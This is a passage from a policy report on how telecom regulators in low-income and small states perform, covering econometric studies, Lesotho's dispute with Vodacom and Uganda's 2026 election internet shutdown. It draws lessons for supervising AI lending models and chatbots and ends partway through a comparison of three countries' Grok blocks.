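"Privatised" and "regulator" equal 1 for yes and 0 for no. The other factors include income, population and the risk that the government will seize property. Each country has its own starting level, which removes lasting differences such as geography, and each year has its own adjustment, which removes changes that affected every country, such as cheaper equipment. The change associated with privatisation is b without a separate regulator and b + d with one.

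| | Sample average | Change with privatisation, no separate regulator | Change with privatisation, separate regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lines per 100 people | 4.45 | −1.45 | −0.21 |
| Lines the network could connect, per 100 people | 5.30 | −1.48 | +0.09 |
| Payphones per million people | 816 | −220 | +648 |

A loss of 1.45 lines per 100 people is large, since the African countries averaged only 2.94 in 1997. A regulator offset an estimated 1.24 lines of that loss, though the likely range is wide, from about 0.2 to 2.3. In a country that had not privatised, a regulator made almost no difference to the number of lines. Malawi was in that position when Allen surveyed southern Africa in 2003.

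Wallsten offered two explanations for the loss of lines. Privatisation without regulation may harm customers, because a private monopoly can earn more from fewer, more expensive lines. Or governments may be more likely to sell a phone company that is already doing badly, in which case the sale did not cause the poor service. Wallsten also warned that the regulator variable is better understood as a sign that a government was willing to reform. It leaves out the agency's budget, staff, training and enforcement powers, and Wallsten wanted later researchers to collect data on all of these.

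The order of reforms seems to matter too. *Telecommunications Reform and Performance* (Estache, Goicoechea and Manacorda, 2006) reports that a later study by Wallsten, covering 200 countries from 1985 to 1999, found more phone investment and wider access where the government created the regulator before selling the phone company. A regulator created afterwards has to supervise a company whose licence the government has already signed.

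### Better measures of a regulator

A yes-or-no measure of whether a country has a separate regulator gives the same score to a regulator with wide powers and one with almost none. Gutiérrez and Berg partly dealt with this problem in *Telecommunications Liberalization and Regulatory Governance*, a study of 19 Latin American and Caribbean countries, by giving a country a "yes" only if its regulator had enforcement powers and was reasonably neutral. Countries that met this test had more phone lines per person, after allowing for income and other factors.

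However, Gutiérrez and Berg deliberately left privatisation out of the calculation, so their regulator measure may also reflect the effects of a sale. They acknowledged that it might be best to treat the measure as a proxy for serious reform in general, including privatisation and easier entry for competitors.

Gutiérrez (2002), in *Regulatory Governance in the Latin American Telecommunications Sector*, built an index that scores autonomy, accountability, clear roles, transparency and participation. Gutiérrez (2003), in *The Effect of Endogenous Regulation on Telecommunications Expansion and Efficiency*, used an index of regulatory quality to study 22 Latin American countries from 1980 to 1997. Countries with better scores had larger and more efficient networks. Competition and privatisation also helped, and privatisation reduced unmet demand for phone lines by 10 to 18%, according to Gasmi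 and Recuero Virto (2009), in *The Determinants and Impact of Telecommunications Reforms in Developing Countries*.

The index is an improvement, but it still scores the rules as written. Maiorano and Stern (2007), in *Institutions and Infrastructure Investment in Low and Middle-Income Countries*, add that Gutiérrez neglected how phone networks, income and regulation affect one another. They also advise caution about the results that allow for past performance.

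Another difficulty is that laws and phone networks improved at the same time across the region. Gutiérrez's *An Index of Telecommunication Regulatory Frameworks*, an earlier study covering 24 countries, found that the region's average score rose from 0.33 in the late 1980s to 0.74 in 1996–97. Over the same period, phone lines rose from about 7 to 12 per 100 people. Researchers can therefore learn only from differences in timing between countries, and a sample of 22 offers few of those.

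### Prices, productivity and faults

Estache and colleagues looked at a wider set of outcomes in 204 rich and poor countries from 1990 to 2003. They used ITU's definition of an independent regulator, one whose structure, funding and decisions are separate from those of the ministry and the main operator. The share of developing countries with such a regulator rose from 5% to 65% over those years.

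Reform looks very successful in a simple comparison of developing countries in 2003. Those with both a regulator and private investment in fixed lines had 412 phone subscribers per 1,000 people, while those with neither had 181. Countries with only a regulator had 191, hardly more than those with neither.

Estache and colleagues then controlled for other differences, including corruption and investment risk. Countries with a regulator had cheaper local calls and more lines per employee, but the regulator had no clear effect on the number of subscribers or on monthly fees. Private investment was associated with more subscribers but also with higher monthly fees.

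Countries with a regulator also reported more telephone faults. Service may have been worse, but Estache and colleagues point out that reform can improve the reporting system, so the records include faults that nobody counted before. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations because they count only reported faults, and the number of reports depends on how easy it is to make one.

The main weakness of this study is its assumption that a country's phone service did not influence its decision to reform. Estache and colleagues said later work should fix this. They also repeated Wallsten's warning that regulators have a reason to call themselves independent even when they are not fully so.

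### Did regulators cause the improvement?

Suppose two countries each have three phone lines per 100 people in 1990. The first has reliable courts and ministers who keep their promises. It creates a regulator in 1995, and a foreign company that trusts the courts builds a network, which brings the country to nine lines per 100 people by 2000. The second has unreliable courts and no regulator, and reaches five. Good government produced both the regulator and the investment, and the company might have come without a regulator, so comparing the two countries doesn't show that the regulator caused the four extra lines.

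Comparing each country with its own past, as Wallsten did, solves this problem only if the quality of government stays the same. It does not help if a reforming party took office and both improved the courts and created the regulator.

Causation can also run the other way. A government may create a regulator because phone service is poor. Regulators then appear alongside poor service in the data, which makes them look less useful than they are.

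Gasmi and Recuero Virto found signs of both problems in 86 developing countries between 1985 and 1999. Countries with better institutions were more likely to create a separate regulator, and so were countries where the number of fixed lines was growing slowly. The first pattern would make a simple comparison overstate what regulators achieved and the second would make it understate this, so nobody can say in advance which way the comparison is biased.

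Gasmi and Recuero Virto first found that the creation of regulators helped to predict later growth in fixed lines, and that growth in lines helped to predict the later creation of regulators. They then estimated the regulator's effect using older values of the data, reasoning that this year's phone service cannot have caused something that happened several years ago.

Without this correction, creating a regulator was associated with growth in lines about 2.3 percentage points higher two years later. With the correction, the estimate rose to 4.2 points but became so uncertain that the true effect could easily be zero. This does not show that regulators had no effect. Many of them were only a few years old when the data end in 1999, and a two-year-old agency may not have resolved its first dispute.

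Maiorano and Stern dealt with the problem differently, and reached a more favourable result. They studied mobile phones in 30 low- and middle-income countries from 1990 to 2004, and estimated three equations together:

- Mobile subscribers per person depend on income, regulation, investment and other factors.
- Income depends on mobile subscribers, the quality of the country's institutions and other factors.
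- Regulation depends on income, institutions and other factors.

Maiorano and Stern found that regulation increased the number of mobile subscribers, and that more subscribers raised income per person. Their method allows for the possibility that richer countries buy more phones, that phones make countries richer, and that richer or better-governed countries create better regulators.

The third equation, which is meant to explain why some countries have better regulation, is the weakest. Maiorano and Stern described their results for it as less convincing, and an error in one equation can also distort the other two. Like most earlier researchers, Maiorano and Stern used a yes-or-no measure of legal features, such as separation from the ministry or independent funding.

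Of the two studies that do the most to separate cause from effect, one finds no reliable benefit from separate regulators for fixed lines, and the other finds a benefit for mobile phones. Both could be right, since they cover different periods and technologies.

### Levy and Spiller's argument, and Jamaica

In *Regulations, Institutions, and Commitment* (1996), the economists Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller suggested why the same kind of regulator might succeed in one country and fail in another. They start from the premise that a phone company cannot take its network away once it has built it.

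Suppose a company spends $100 million on cables that cost $10 million a year to run, and expects customers to pay $25 million a year. After the company has laid the cables, a government facing an election could force prices down until customers pay only $12 million a year. The company would keep the network running, because it would still earn $2 million a year more than the running costs, but it would need 50 years to recover its investment. A company that expects this will not lay the cables.

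An independent regulator is one remedy, because it has less reason than a minister to keep prices low to win votes. Levy and Spiller objected that a government able to create a regulator may also be able to abolish it, replace its head or rewrite its law. The regulator can reassure investors only if something else, such as the courts or an opposition able to block new laws, can hold the government to its promise.

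In Jamaica, which is slightly too large to count as a small state, one party usually controlled parliament and could change the law quickly. A regulator created by an ordinary law would therefore have given investors little protection. But the courts were independent, with a final appeal to the Privy Council in London, and they could enforce a contract against the government. Jamaica wrote its promises to the phone company, including a guaranteed level of profit, into the company's licence rather than leave prices to a regulator's judgement.

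Cable & Wireless, a British company, ended up with 82% of the operator. Phone lines per person grew 5.0% a year before privatisation and 16.6% a year afterwards, according to Gutiérrez and Berg.

This success had a drawback, because the terms that gave the investor the security it wanted were bad for customers. According to Gutiérrez, the government did not invite competing bids for the sale or require the company to expand the network. Jamaica had also agreed to keep its market closed until 2010 or later, though by the late 1990s it was negotiating an earlier opening.

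The Jamaican figures are also weak evidence on their own, because phone growth changed for many reasons. Gutiérrez and Berg give the same figures for four small states in the region that privatised at about the same time:

| Country | Year of sale | Yearly growth in lines per person before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica (comparator) | 1989 | 5.0% | 16.6% |
| Guyana | 1991 | −2.4% | 24.1% |
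| Barbados | 1989 | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Belize | 1988 | 12.1% | 9.5% |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 1990 | 15.0% | 5.0% |

Growth rose in only one of the four small states. Cable & Wireless also held large stakes in Barbados and in Trinidad and Tobago, so the same foreign owner had very different results.

The regional averages favour privatisation mainly because of Peru and Bolivia, which sold their phone companies last and have only a few years of data after the sale, with very high growth. Growth rose from 5.7% to 13.5% in the 11 countries that sold, and from 5.1% to 8.7% in the 12 that did not. Without Peru and Bolivia, growth rose by 4.4 percentage points in the privatising countries, against 3.6 points in the countries that kept state ownership.

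Researchers have also disagreed about whether regulators can make up for weak courts. Gual and Trillas found that countries with a weak rule of law tended to create more independent regulators, which suggests that governments used regulators as a substitute for strong courts. Maiorano and Stern report that Cubbin and Stern found the opposite pattern in electricity, where good regulation and the rule of law went together. Levy and Spiller's argument fits the electricity result better. Weak courts may give a government a stronger reason to create a regulator but also make it harder for that regulator to reassure anyone.

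Governments can also use international commitments to make reform more credible. Djiofack-Zebaze and Keck (2006), in *Telecommunications Services in Africa*, treated WTO commitments this way. Other WTO members can challenge a government that breaks such a commitment.

The argument matters less for mobile phones. Andonova and Diaz-Serrano (2007), in *Political Institutions and the Development of Telecommunications*, found that the quality of a country's political institutions had a much smaller effect on mobile phones than on other telecom services. A likely reason is that mobile operators put less money into equipment they cannot move or resell. This may help explain why mobile networks spread quickly in countries where investors had avoided fixed lines.

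### Competition as the rival explanation

Many governments licensed new mobile operators in the same years that they created regulators, so gains that seem to come from regulators may have come from competition. In Wallsten's results, each mobile operator outside the old monopoly was associated with 0.25 more fixed lines per 100 people and 98 more payphones per million. Each was also associated with local calls about one cent cheaper, against an average price of seven cents, although the price data are sparse. These associations were not clearly different in countries with a separate regulator.

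Wallsten suggested that a mobile competitor put pressure on the incumbent even though few people could afford a mobile phone. Customers and officials could compare the two companies, and the competitor could expand quickly if the incumbent served people badly.

Gasmi and Recuero Virto found that competition in digital mobile services was associated with more fixed lines, while competition in older analogue services was associated with fewer. Analogue licences brought little real competition because governments had usually given them to the existing phone company and the technology could serve few users. Their result for digital competition held after they corrected for reverse causation, but only just.

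The strongest recent evidence comes from *Political Determinants of Competition in the Mobile Telecommunication Industry* (Faccio and Zingales, 2017), which covers 148 countries. It uses ITU's regulatory scores, excluding six questions that mostly measure how competitive the market already is. Countries with higher scores had less concentrated markets, lower prices and lower profit margins. A score one standard deviation higher (a common measure of how widely countries differ) was associated with a mobile internet price about a fifth of a standard deviation lower.

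Some individual rules had large effects. Number portability, which lets customers keep their phone number when they change operator, was associated with a four-percentage-point fall in the combined market share of the two largest operators and a $10 lower price for a monthly plan with one gigabyte of mobile data. In Israel, a richer and larger country included for comparison, the score rose from 17.5 to 52 between 2010 and 2012, and operators' average revenue per user fell by a third.

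Faccio and Zingales found no sign that pro-competition rules reduced investment or the quality of service, although operators often argue that lower prices leave them less money to invest.

They also examined why some governments avoid these rules. They used the biographies of 6,121 people at 410 mobile operators to calculate how many of each country's telecom executives and board members had been heads of state, ministers or members of parliament, or had worked for one. Countries with more of these connections had rules less favorable to competition. An increase of one standard deviation in connections was associated with a score a quarter of a standard deviation lower.

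More democratic countries had more competitive rules. Eswatini, then called Swaziland, scored zero for democracy and was among the ten countries with the least competitive rules.

Faccio and Zingales measured political connections at only one point in time, so former ministers may have helped operators obtain favourable rules, or operators that already had favourable rules may have hired former ministers to protect those rules. The scores also depend largely on what governments tell ITU. The link between rules and prices is more convincing because it also appears, somewhat more weakly, when each country is compared with itself between 2003 and 2013.

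This study makes it harder to treat competition and regulation as separate explanations. The regulator is often the body that orders operators to offer number portability, settles their disputes about it and fines those that delay. Faccio and Zingales could not identify any group of rules, including those on the regulator's independence, as more important than the others. A regulator may therefore do most of its good by helping competitors enter the market, and may do little good if it protects an existing monopoly, even if it looks independent.

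### What carries over to AI

These studies measure phone lines, prices, investment and productivity, but not protection from harm. All four could improve while operators overcharged the poor or leaked customers' call records. For the loan model, the equivalent measures would be the number of loans and the interest rate, and both could improve while the lender kept refusing women who would have repaid.

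Levy and Spiller's theory also addresses a different danger, that governments would take what phone companies had invested in physical networks. The software company that built the loan model runs it on servers abroad and may have nothing in the country for a government to take. Here the customers need protection, and a promise to leave the company alone would not help them.

Their point about courts does apply to AI. A lender ordered to stop using a model can appeal, delay or ignore the order, and only a court can make it comply. If ministers can dismiss the regulator's head or change the law during the case, the lender has a good reason to wait. Naming the telecom regulator as the AI supervisor changes only whether a supervisor exists, which is the equivalent of the yes-or-no variable in Wallsten's calculation.

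Competition is likely to protect people less well from a bad loan model than from a bad phone service. A customer who notices dropped calls or high prices can change operator, but someone who is refused a loan sees only the refusal. A rival lender can profit by finding reliable borrowers whom others turn away, but it will not find them if it buys its model from the same foreign company, or cannot see their payment history because another operator holds it.

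Number portability worked by making it easier for customers to leave. Regulators could adopt a rule letting customers take their mobile-money payment records to another lender, which might have a similar effect and would be cheaper than auditing every model. They would have to guard against fraud, leaks, and lenders that pressure people to share more data than necessary.

The puzzle over telephone faults could arise again when researchers evaluate an AI supervisor. If a regulator makes it easy to complain about automated decisions, complaints will rise, and the regulator will appear to have made things worse in a simple before-and-after comparison. It would be better to have independent reviewers check a sample of refused loan applications each year, starting before the regulator takes on the work. Without figures from before the change, researchers would again have to compare countries that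 differ in many other ways.

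## How independent are they in practice?

Telecom regulators in low-income and small states are usually more independent in law than in practice. Uganda's regulator scores as well as Poland's on the ITU's measure of regulatory authority, yet it closed the country's internet two days before the 2026 election on a security committee's recommendation. In Lesotho, a minister dismissed the chair of the regulator's board, who had missed the minister's phone calls. Both cases made the news because they were dramatic, so they show that such things can happen but are weaker evidence of how often they do.

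Formal independence is the legal protection a regulator has from ministers and companies, through rules on appointments, dismissals, budgets and appeals. Actual independence is how far the regulator makes decisions without interference.

### What the ITU score counts

ITU's tracker awards up to two points on each of its 50 indicators, which fall into four groups: the regulator's authority (20 points), its mandate (22), the rules for the market (30) and the state of competition (28).

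Only three of the ten authority indicators deal directly with independence: whether a separate regulator exists, whether it decides autonomously and whether its funding comes from several sources. Together they are worth at most six of the 100 points. The others include enforcement powers, public consultations and the existence of a competition authority, which is separate from the regulator. No indicator covers who appoints the regulator's head or how often governments dismiss the head.

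ITU reports these averages in its May 2026 note:

| | Total score, 2007 | Total score, 2024 | Authority score, 2007 | Authority score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least developed countries | 33.8 | 63.7 | 8.8 | 13.5 |
| Small island developing states | 34.6 | 63.0 | 7.5 | 12.9 |
| World | 46.2 | 73.0 | 11.2 | 15.0 |

These UN groups only partly match the low-income and small states discussed here. For example, the least developed countries include Bangladesh and Lesotho, and the island group includes Singapore and Cuba.

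The least developed countries gained 29.9 points, of which new market rules added 10.6, competition added 9.1, and the regulator's authority added only 4.7. ITU also found that institutions changed more slowly than market rules. A government can therefore raise its score substantially without giving its regulator more freedom.

Individual countries' scores are harder to believe. In 2024 Uganda had 16 of the 20 authority points, the same as Poland and one more than Slovakia. Eswatini, for which Faccio and Zingales had recorded a democracy score of zero, had 19, the same as the United States. Afghanistan, under the Taliban, had 12, only two fewer than in 2007. Liberia is listed with 22 points out of 20, and the mistake carries through to its total, which is given as 82.3 but cannot be higher than 80.3.

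Governments supply most of the data through questionnaires, such as the one ITU (2020) sent out. A 2010 ITU self-assessment form asked, yes or no, whether the country had a separate regulator, meaning one independent of operators and the ministry in its finances, structure and decisions. Few officials would answer "no" because a minister had called their regulator to influence a decision.

Scores can also rise quickly. Egypt, a larger country included for comparison, went from 74.5 to 88.5 points in a year and climbed 54 places, according to *Egypt moves up 54 positions to occupy the 41st ranking* (2021), a statement by its regulator, NTRA. Laws can change that fast, but habits of interference probably take longer to change.

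ITU cites an audit in which the European Commission's experts on such indexes found the tracker conceptually sound and statistically coherent. The audit is a much stronger reason to trust how ITU combines the answers than to trust the answers themselves.

### Measuring what happens in practice

Economists ran into the same problem with central banks. In 1992 Alex Cukierman and colleagues found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often the governor changed was a better guide to actual independence, and frequent changes were associated with higher inflation.

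The same count would be easy to make for telecom regulators. If the head has a five-year term, one change every five years is normal. A new head after every election or cabinet reshuffle suggests that the job depends on the minister. Low turnover doesn't prove independence, though, because a head who always obeys the minister may keep the job for decades.

The political scientist Martino Maggetti compared regulators in Western Europe in 2007 and concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. If that is true in countries with strong courts, a legal score is an even less reliable guide where courts are slow and governments can easily change the law.

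Neither approach shows whether a regulator would act against someone powerful. The most direct evidence is a decision that hurt a minister or a large company, and what then happened to the decision and the people who made it. Lesotho provides an unusually complete example.

### Lesotho's fine on Vodacom

Lesotho, with about 2.1 million people, is slightly too large to count as a small state and is not low-income, but its phone market resembles those of many small states. The country has two mobile operators, and the larger, Vodacom Lesotho, had 1.2 million subscribers in 2020.

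The dispute began in 2019 over mobile money. The Lesotho Communications Authority (LCA) charges operators fees based on their revenue, and it counted revenue from M-Pesa, Vodacom's mobile-money service. Vodacom objected, but the LCA refused to change the bill and added a penalty of 8.2 million maloti, or 20% of the fees it said Vodacom owed, according to Newsday. Vodacom went to court.

The LCA also questioned Vodacom's accounts, because the head of the firm that audited them was the sister-in-law of Vodacom Lesotho's chair. In September 2020 it fined the company M134 million, about $7.7 million at the 2022 exchange rate. It suspended 70% of the fine and demanded the remaining M40.2 million by 7 October. Vodacom did not pay, and the LCA revoked its licence the next day. The High Court blocked the revocation that evening (Phakela 2020, *Vodacom-LCA fight spills into the courts*).

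Vodacom had several legal arguments:

- The LCA's own rules allowed 14 days for a court to review a fine, and the LCA had not waited that long.
- The LCA had enforced the Companies Act, which was the job of the Registrar of Companies.
- The Companies Act did not count an in-law as a relative.
- M-Pesa was a financial service, which the central bank regulated.

The argument about relatives shows how much the choice of law matters. LesothoLII's *Communications Act, 2012* (2012) counts an in-law as an immediate relative, but the LCA had based its finding on the Companies Act. An operator whose regulator asked about a loan model could use the M-Pesa argument just as well.

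Vodacom also argued that it was too important to switch off. About 661,000 people used M-Pesa, and two commercial banks held customers' balances of M209 million in trust accounts. Vodacom warned that a panic could cause a run on those banks, and that 23,000 jobs depended on the company directly or indirectly. Vodacom supplied these figures to support its own case, but the prime minister also thought that revoking the licence would have paralysed the economy.

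The LCA's power to revoke a licence was therefore weaker than it looked, because using it against a company that most of the country relied on would have hurt the customers the LCA was supposed to protect. A regulator would have more leverage if it could stop one product, such as automatic lending, without shutting down the phone network.

The High Court heard the main case in December 2020 but never ruled on it. In November 2022 the two sides settled, and the court set aside the fine, the finding about the auditor and the decision to count M-Pesa revenue. Vodacom agreed to pay M4 million, 3% of the original fine (Phakela, *Vodacom, LCA reach M4 million settlement*). The LCA's lawyer said the payment was not necessarily a fine or an admission of guilt. The court had protected Vodacom from a hasty revocation, but it never decided whether the LCA had been right about the fees.

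### The minister, the chair and the chief executive

The people who had fined Vodacom had left the LCA by the time it settled with the company. In May 2021 the communications minister, Keketso Sello, recommended that the LCA's board suspend its chief executive, 'Mamarame Matela. The stated reason was a M500 million contract that the LCA had awarded to Global Voice Group (GVG) in 2020 for a system to monitor phone traffic and revenue.

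The board first resolved to support Matela and offered her counselling and help with security (Boloetse, 2021, *LCA backtracks on CEO under probe*). Its chair, Motanyane Makara, voted against suspending her. Sello wrote to Makara that he believed Makara had deliberately not taken his calls (Public Eye, 2021, *LCA chairman fired*). Sello suspended Makara on 27 May and gave him until 4 June to defend himself, but dismissed him with effect from 31 May (Mohloboli, 2021, *LCA board chairperson sacked*).

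Sello suspended Matela a few days later. *Hefty legal bill for LCA CEO, board chair* (Boloetse, 2021) reports that a court dismissed Matela and Makara's challenge and ordered them to pay costs. Matela's contract expired in March 2022 and was not renewed. She later entered parliament for another party.

Sello may have had a good reason to want an investigation. He and Matela accused each other of corruption over the GVG contract, and both denied it. Sello's treatment of the chair, Makara, is more troubling. Makara held that the minister could make recommendations to the board but not give it orders. If Makara was right, he lost his post for using the independence the law gave him.

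Party politics may have mattered too. Mohloboli's sources said that Makara, Matela and most of the board belonged to a junior party in the governing coalition, whose leader was communications minister when they were appointed. The main party then took over the ministry. Makara confirmed his membership but said he had applied like everyone else and was qualified.

There are two opposite explanations of the affair. Phakela's *LCA boss fights suspension* reports Matela's claim that her suspension was meant to protect Vodacom, and she later accused the company of "regulatory and state capture" in an open letter printed by the Lesotho Times. She had lost her job, so her claim needs more support than her own word. The other explanation is that the previous government had used the LCA against Vodacom because the company had given phone records to the police in a murder investigation that reached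 the then prime minister. ITWeb Africa's *Murder mystery haunts Vodacom in Lesotho* repeated this from local media, which cited unnamed sources. The timing fits only in part, because the fee dispute had already begun in 2019 and that prime minister had left office before the September 2020 fine.

Whichever explanation is correct, the change of leadership led the LCA to give up its largest fine and go to court to cancel its own contract with GVG. The LCA lost in the High Court in September 2025 and in the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Tsiane's *Govt dealt huge blow in M500m 'spy tool' battle*. The High Court noted that the LCA's highest governing body had approved GVG's appointment. An AI company that dislikes an order could conclude that it may be enough to appeal and wait for a new chief executive.

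The LCA has since acted against Vodacom more successfully. In 2025, after 138 subscribers reported unexplained changes, it found that the company had restricted customers' use of airtime without warning them. It ordered Vodacom to reverse the restrictions, and the company admitted fault, according to GroundUp's *Lesotho regulator finds Vodacom guilty of unfair market practices*. The order was narrow, dealt with an ordinary consumer matter, rested on clear evidence and did not threaten the network. A first order about a loan model would have a better chance if it shared these features.

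Vodacom Lesotho (2026) reports that the company also belongs to the group reviewing the Communications Act, so it has a say in the rules. Consulting an operator is normal, and it knows things the government does not. But customers who could not get a loan are unlikely to be in that group.

### Who names the board

Politicians appoint telecom regulators' boards in most countries, including rich ones. In Uganda the minister appoints the board with the cabinet's approval. In Ghana, a larger country included for comparison, the president appoints it. Political appointment does little harm if members then have fixed terms, can lose their posts only for stated reasons and can challenge a dismissal before it takes effect. Makara's dismissal took effect before his deadline to reply, so his court case came too late to protect the board's vote.

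Ghana's regulator, the National Communications Authority, proposed a new law for itself in October 2025. Its *Public Consultation* (2025) lists the independence and accountability of the sector's administration among the bill's aims. The bill would also require the regulator to implement the minister's policy directives systematically. That requirement is compatible with independence if "policy" means general goals, such as extending coverage to villages, but not if a minister can describe an instruction about one company or one AI system as policy.

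The bill also has useful protections. It would pay the legal costs of a member sued over official acts done in good faith, which matters to anyone who has to sign an order against a large company. The regulator could obtain the information it needs from any person, not only licensees. But the public had only two weeks to comment, and the official who issued the notice was an acting director general. Lesotho's regulator, too, had an acting chief executive when it settled with Vodacom. An acting head usually has no fixed term and may be hoping for the permanent job.

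### Uganda's election shutdowns

At 6 p.m. on 13 January 2026, two days before a general election, Uganda's regulator, UCC, had every mobile operator and internet provider suspend public internet access. Its directive mentioned online misinformation and electoral fraud, according to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda blanket internet shutdown violates rights* (2026). Operators also had to stop selling and registering new SIM cards and suspend data roaming abroad, according to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' *Press Release on the Suspension of Public Internet Access* (2026).

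UCC said it had followed a "strong recommendation" from the Inter-Agency Security Committee, allAfrica reported. UCC and the ICT ministry had earlier given assurances about internet access, according to the Internet Society Uganda Chapter's *ISOC Uganda Calls for Uninterrupted Internet Access* (2026). New information about security may have persuaded UCC, but its reversal on a security body's advice suggests that it did not make the decision itself.

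UCC ordered providers to block all "non-essential" public traffic, including social media and personal email, until it issued a restoration notice, according to Dawan Africa's *Uganda switches off public internet on eve of polls despite earlier denials* (2026). Operators lost revenue while still paying for masts and staff. The shutdown also reduced UCC's own income, because its levy is a share of operators' revenue.

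Before the 2026 order, Uganda had a four-day national internet shutdown around its 2021 election, followed by a day of blocked services. Starlink, the satellite internet company, disabled its service in Uganda on 1 January 2026 at UCC's request, according to the Internet Society's *Internet access suspended during elections* (2026). This left people with one fewer way around the later order.

These events do not directly lower Uganda's ITU score, because none of the 50 indicators covers shutdowns. Uganda's total of 85 puts it in ITU's highest tier, and it scores 20 of 22 for its mandate. One mandate indicator covers who is in charge of internet content. A regulator that removes fraudulent websites could have the same score as one that switches off the internet before an election.

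The shutdown also shows that UCC is strong enough to get a whole industry to stop selling its main product within hours. But it has difficulty refusing the government, and more staff or a larger budget would not change that. *Uganda takes two steps forward, five steps back on digital rights* (Kisakye, 2026) reports that Uganda was due to defend its digital rights record at a UN review in Geneva in November 2026. Such a review can embarrass a government but has no power to restore network access on election day.

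In Mozambique, a low-income state, the Constitutional Council set a clearer limit in July 2026. It ruled that a government must have lawful authority to order an internet shutdown before it can try to justify one, according to CIPESA's *Mozambique's Internet Shutdown Case* (2026). Under that approach, even a serious warning about misinformation cannot justify a shutdown if no law permits one. Malawi's High Court used similar reasoning in 2012 when it ruled that MACRA had no power to install its monitoring system, although the Supreme Court later allowed the system.

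### When the state owns an operator

A government that owns shares in an operator has a financial reason to want lenient regulation of that company or harsh regulation of its rivals. In Ethiopia, a low-income state, the government owns most of Ethio Telecom, the largest operator, which competes with the privately owned Safaricom Ethiopia. If the regulator fined Ethio Telecom, the state would largely be paying itself, and an order that made the company's services less profitable would reduce the finance ministry's dividends.

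This conflict can affect the oversight of AI. Ethio Telecom runs a mobile-money service, telebirr, through which customers can get small loans. If a lending model there rejected reliable borrowers, the regulator would have to question a company owned by the government that controls the regulator's appointments.

Small state shareholdings can cause suspicion too. Lesotho's government owns a minority share of Econet Telecom Lesotho, Vodacom's only mobile competitor, which would have gained customers if the LCA had closed Vodacom. In the same period, the LCA fined Econet M1.5 million for applying late to renew its licence, compared with M134 million for Vodacom. The offences were different, and the gap does not prove favouritism, but the LCA could have defended the larger fine more easily if the state had owned no part of Econet.

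State ownership does not always make regulators lenient or operators compliant. UCC has complained publicly that Uganda's state-owned operators owe it regulatory fees. The complaint shows some independence, but the fees are unpaid, so that independence may achieve little.

### Too weak against the state, or too useful to it

A regulator with an AI mandate might audit private lenders but leave the government's own systems alone. The Uganda Communications Commission has followed a security committee's advice to shut down the internet, so it seems unlikely to order the police in Kampala to switch off their facial recognition cameras. Even Germany's regulator, whose independence is far better protected, needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can use its AI enforcement powers against a federal tax authority.

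The other danger is that the regulator acts too readily on the government's behalf. Chatbots answer questions about politicians, and AI tools can make fake videos of them, so a government has a plausible reason to ask for control. Some of the problems are real. A convincing fake recording of an election official, for example, could keep voters at home. But UCC also gave "online misinformation" as one of its reasons for shutting down the whole internet.

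The same powers can serve either purpose:

| Power | Use that protects people | Possible misuse | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand a lender's records | Check a loan model for bias | Find out who sends money to an opposition party | The lender replaces names and phone numbers with codes, and the regulator may use the file only for the audit |
| Test a chatbot's answers | Look for dangerous advice on malaria | Look for criticism of the president | The regulator publishes its questions and the standard it applies |
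| Order an AI service to stop | Halt automatic refusals of loans | Block a chatbot before an election | A court must approve the order within days, and it expires unless the court renews it |

These safeguards need courts that act quickly. Lesotho's High Court stopped the revocation of Vodacom's licence on the day it happened, but Vodacom had good lawyers and a lot to lose. Someone who cannot open a chatbot during an election has neither, so the law would have to let citizens' groups bring such cases.

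A narrow mandate would also help. A law that covers automated decisions about people, such as those on loans, jobs and benefits, is much harder to use for censorship than a law against "harmful AI content", especially if the regulator decides what is harmful. Governments could leave false or offensive AI content to the ordinary laws on fraud, defamation and elections, at least until the regulator has refused a minister's request without its head being removed.

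## Can a small state make a foreign AI company comply?

A regulator that can resist pressure from its own ministers still has to get foreign companies to comply. A small state can often get a company to do things that take little effort, such as registering, naming a contact or extending a safeguard it already offers elsewhere. The state has little chance of making the company rebuild a model. In early 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked the chatbot Grok and got promises from the company behind it within weeks, but all three are large markets. No small or low-income state appears to have done the same.

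### What the company would lose

A regulator's leverage depends on how much profit a company would lose if it left the country or the regulator blocked it, compared with the cost of complying. A company that cares only about money complies when the lost profit would be larger.

Suppose a chatbot company operates in a state of 500,000 people, roughly the population of the Maldives. 80% of them use the internet, and the company earns an average of $2 a year per internet user, counting those who never use the chatbot. Its revenue there would be $800,000 a year. Leaving would save perhaps half of that in computing and support costs, so the company would lose about $400,000 a year in profit.

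The table uses the same assumptions for Malaysia and Indonesia. Their populations come from *What Indonesia and Malaysia's Grok ban teaches Small States*, an article by Shareef, a former Maldivian minister. The estimate for a low-income state of 100 million people assumes that 20% are online and that each user brings in $0.50.

| | Internet users | Yearly revenue | Profit lost by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
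| Small state, 500,000 people | 400,000 | $0.8 million | $0.4 million |
| Low-income state, 100 million people | 20 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| Malaysia, 34 million people | 27 million | $54 million | $27 million |
| Indonesia, 275 million people | 220 million | $440 million | $220 million |

The cost of complying depends much less on population. Registering and naming a contact might cost $20,000 a year, which the company would pay in all four countries. Testing the chatbot in the national language and correcting dangerous health advice might cost $300,000, which is barely worth paying in the small state. Adapting a separate version of the model to local law might cost $10 million a year, and only Malaysia and Indonesia could expect the company to do it.

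Whether a company complies also depends on other countries. If it has already built a safeguard to meet a large market's rules, extending it to a small state costs almost nothing. But the company may refuse even a cheap request if it fears that bigger countries will then ask for the same thing.

Blocking the chatbot could also hurt the government. If hospitals and schools depend on it, the company can wait for the public to complain, much as Vodacom could rely on its importance to Lesotho's economy.

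The foreign company that built the loan model, by contrast, may have only one customer in the country. If the mobile-money subsidiary pays it $100,000 a year, the company might drop the contract rather than open its model to an auditor. The lender can't leave so easily, since all its customers are in the country. A regulator with authority over the lender could therefore order it to use only providers whose contracts guarantee access to records and tests.

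### How three countries blocked Grok

By late December 2025, many users of the social network X were asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photos of women and children to make them appear undressed. In January 2026, three Southeast Asian governments blocked Grok.

| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Communications ministry | Telecom regulator, MCMC | Telecom regulator, at the request of the technology ministry and its cybercrime centre |
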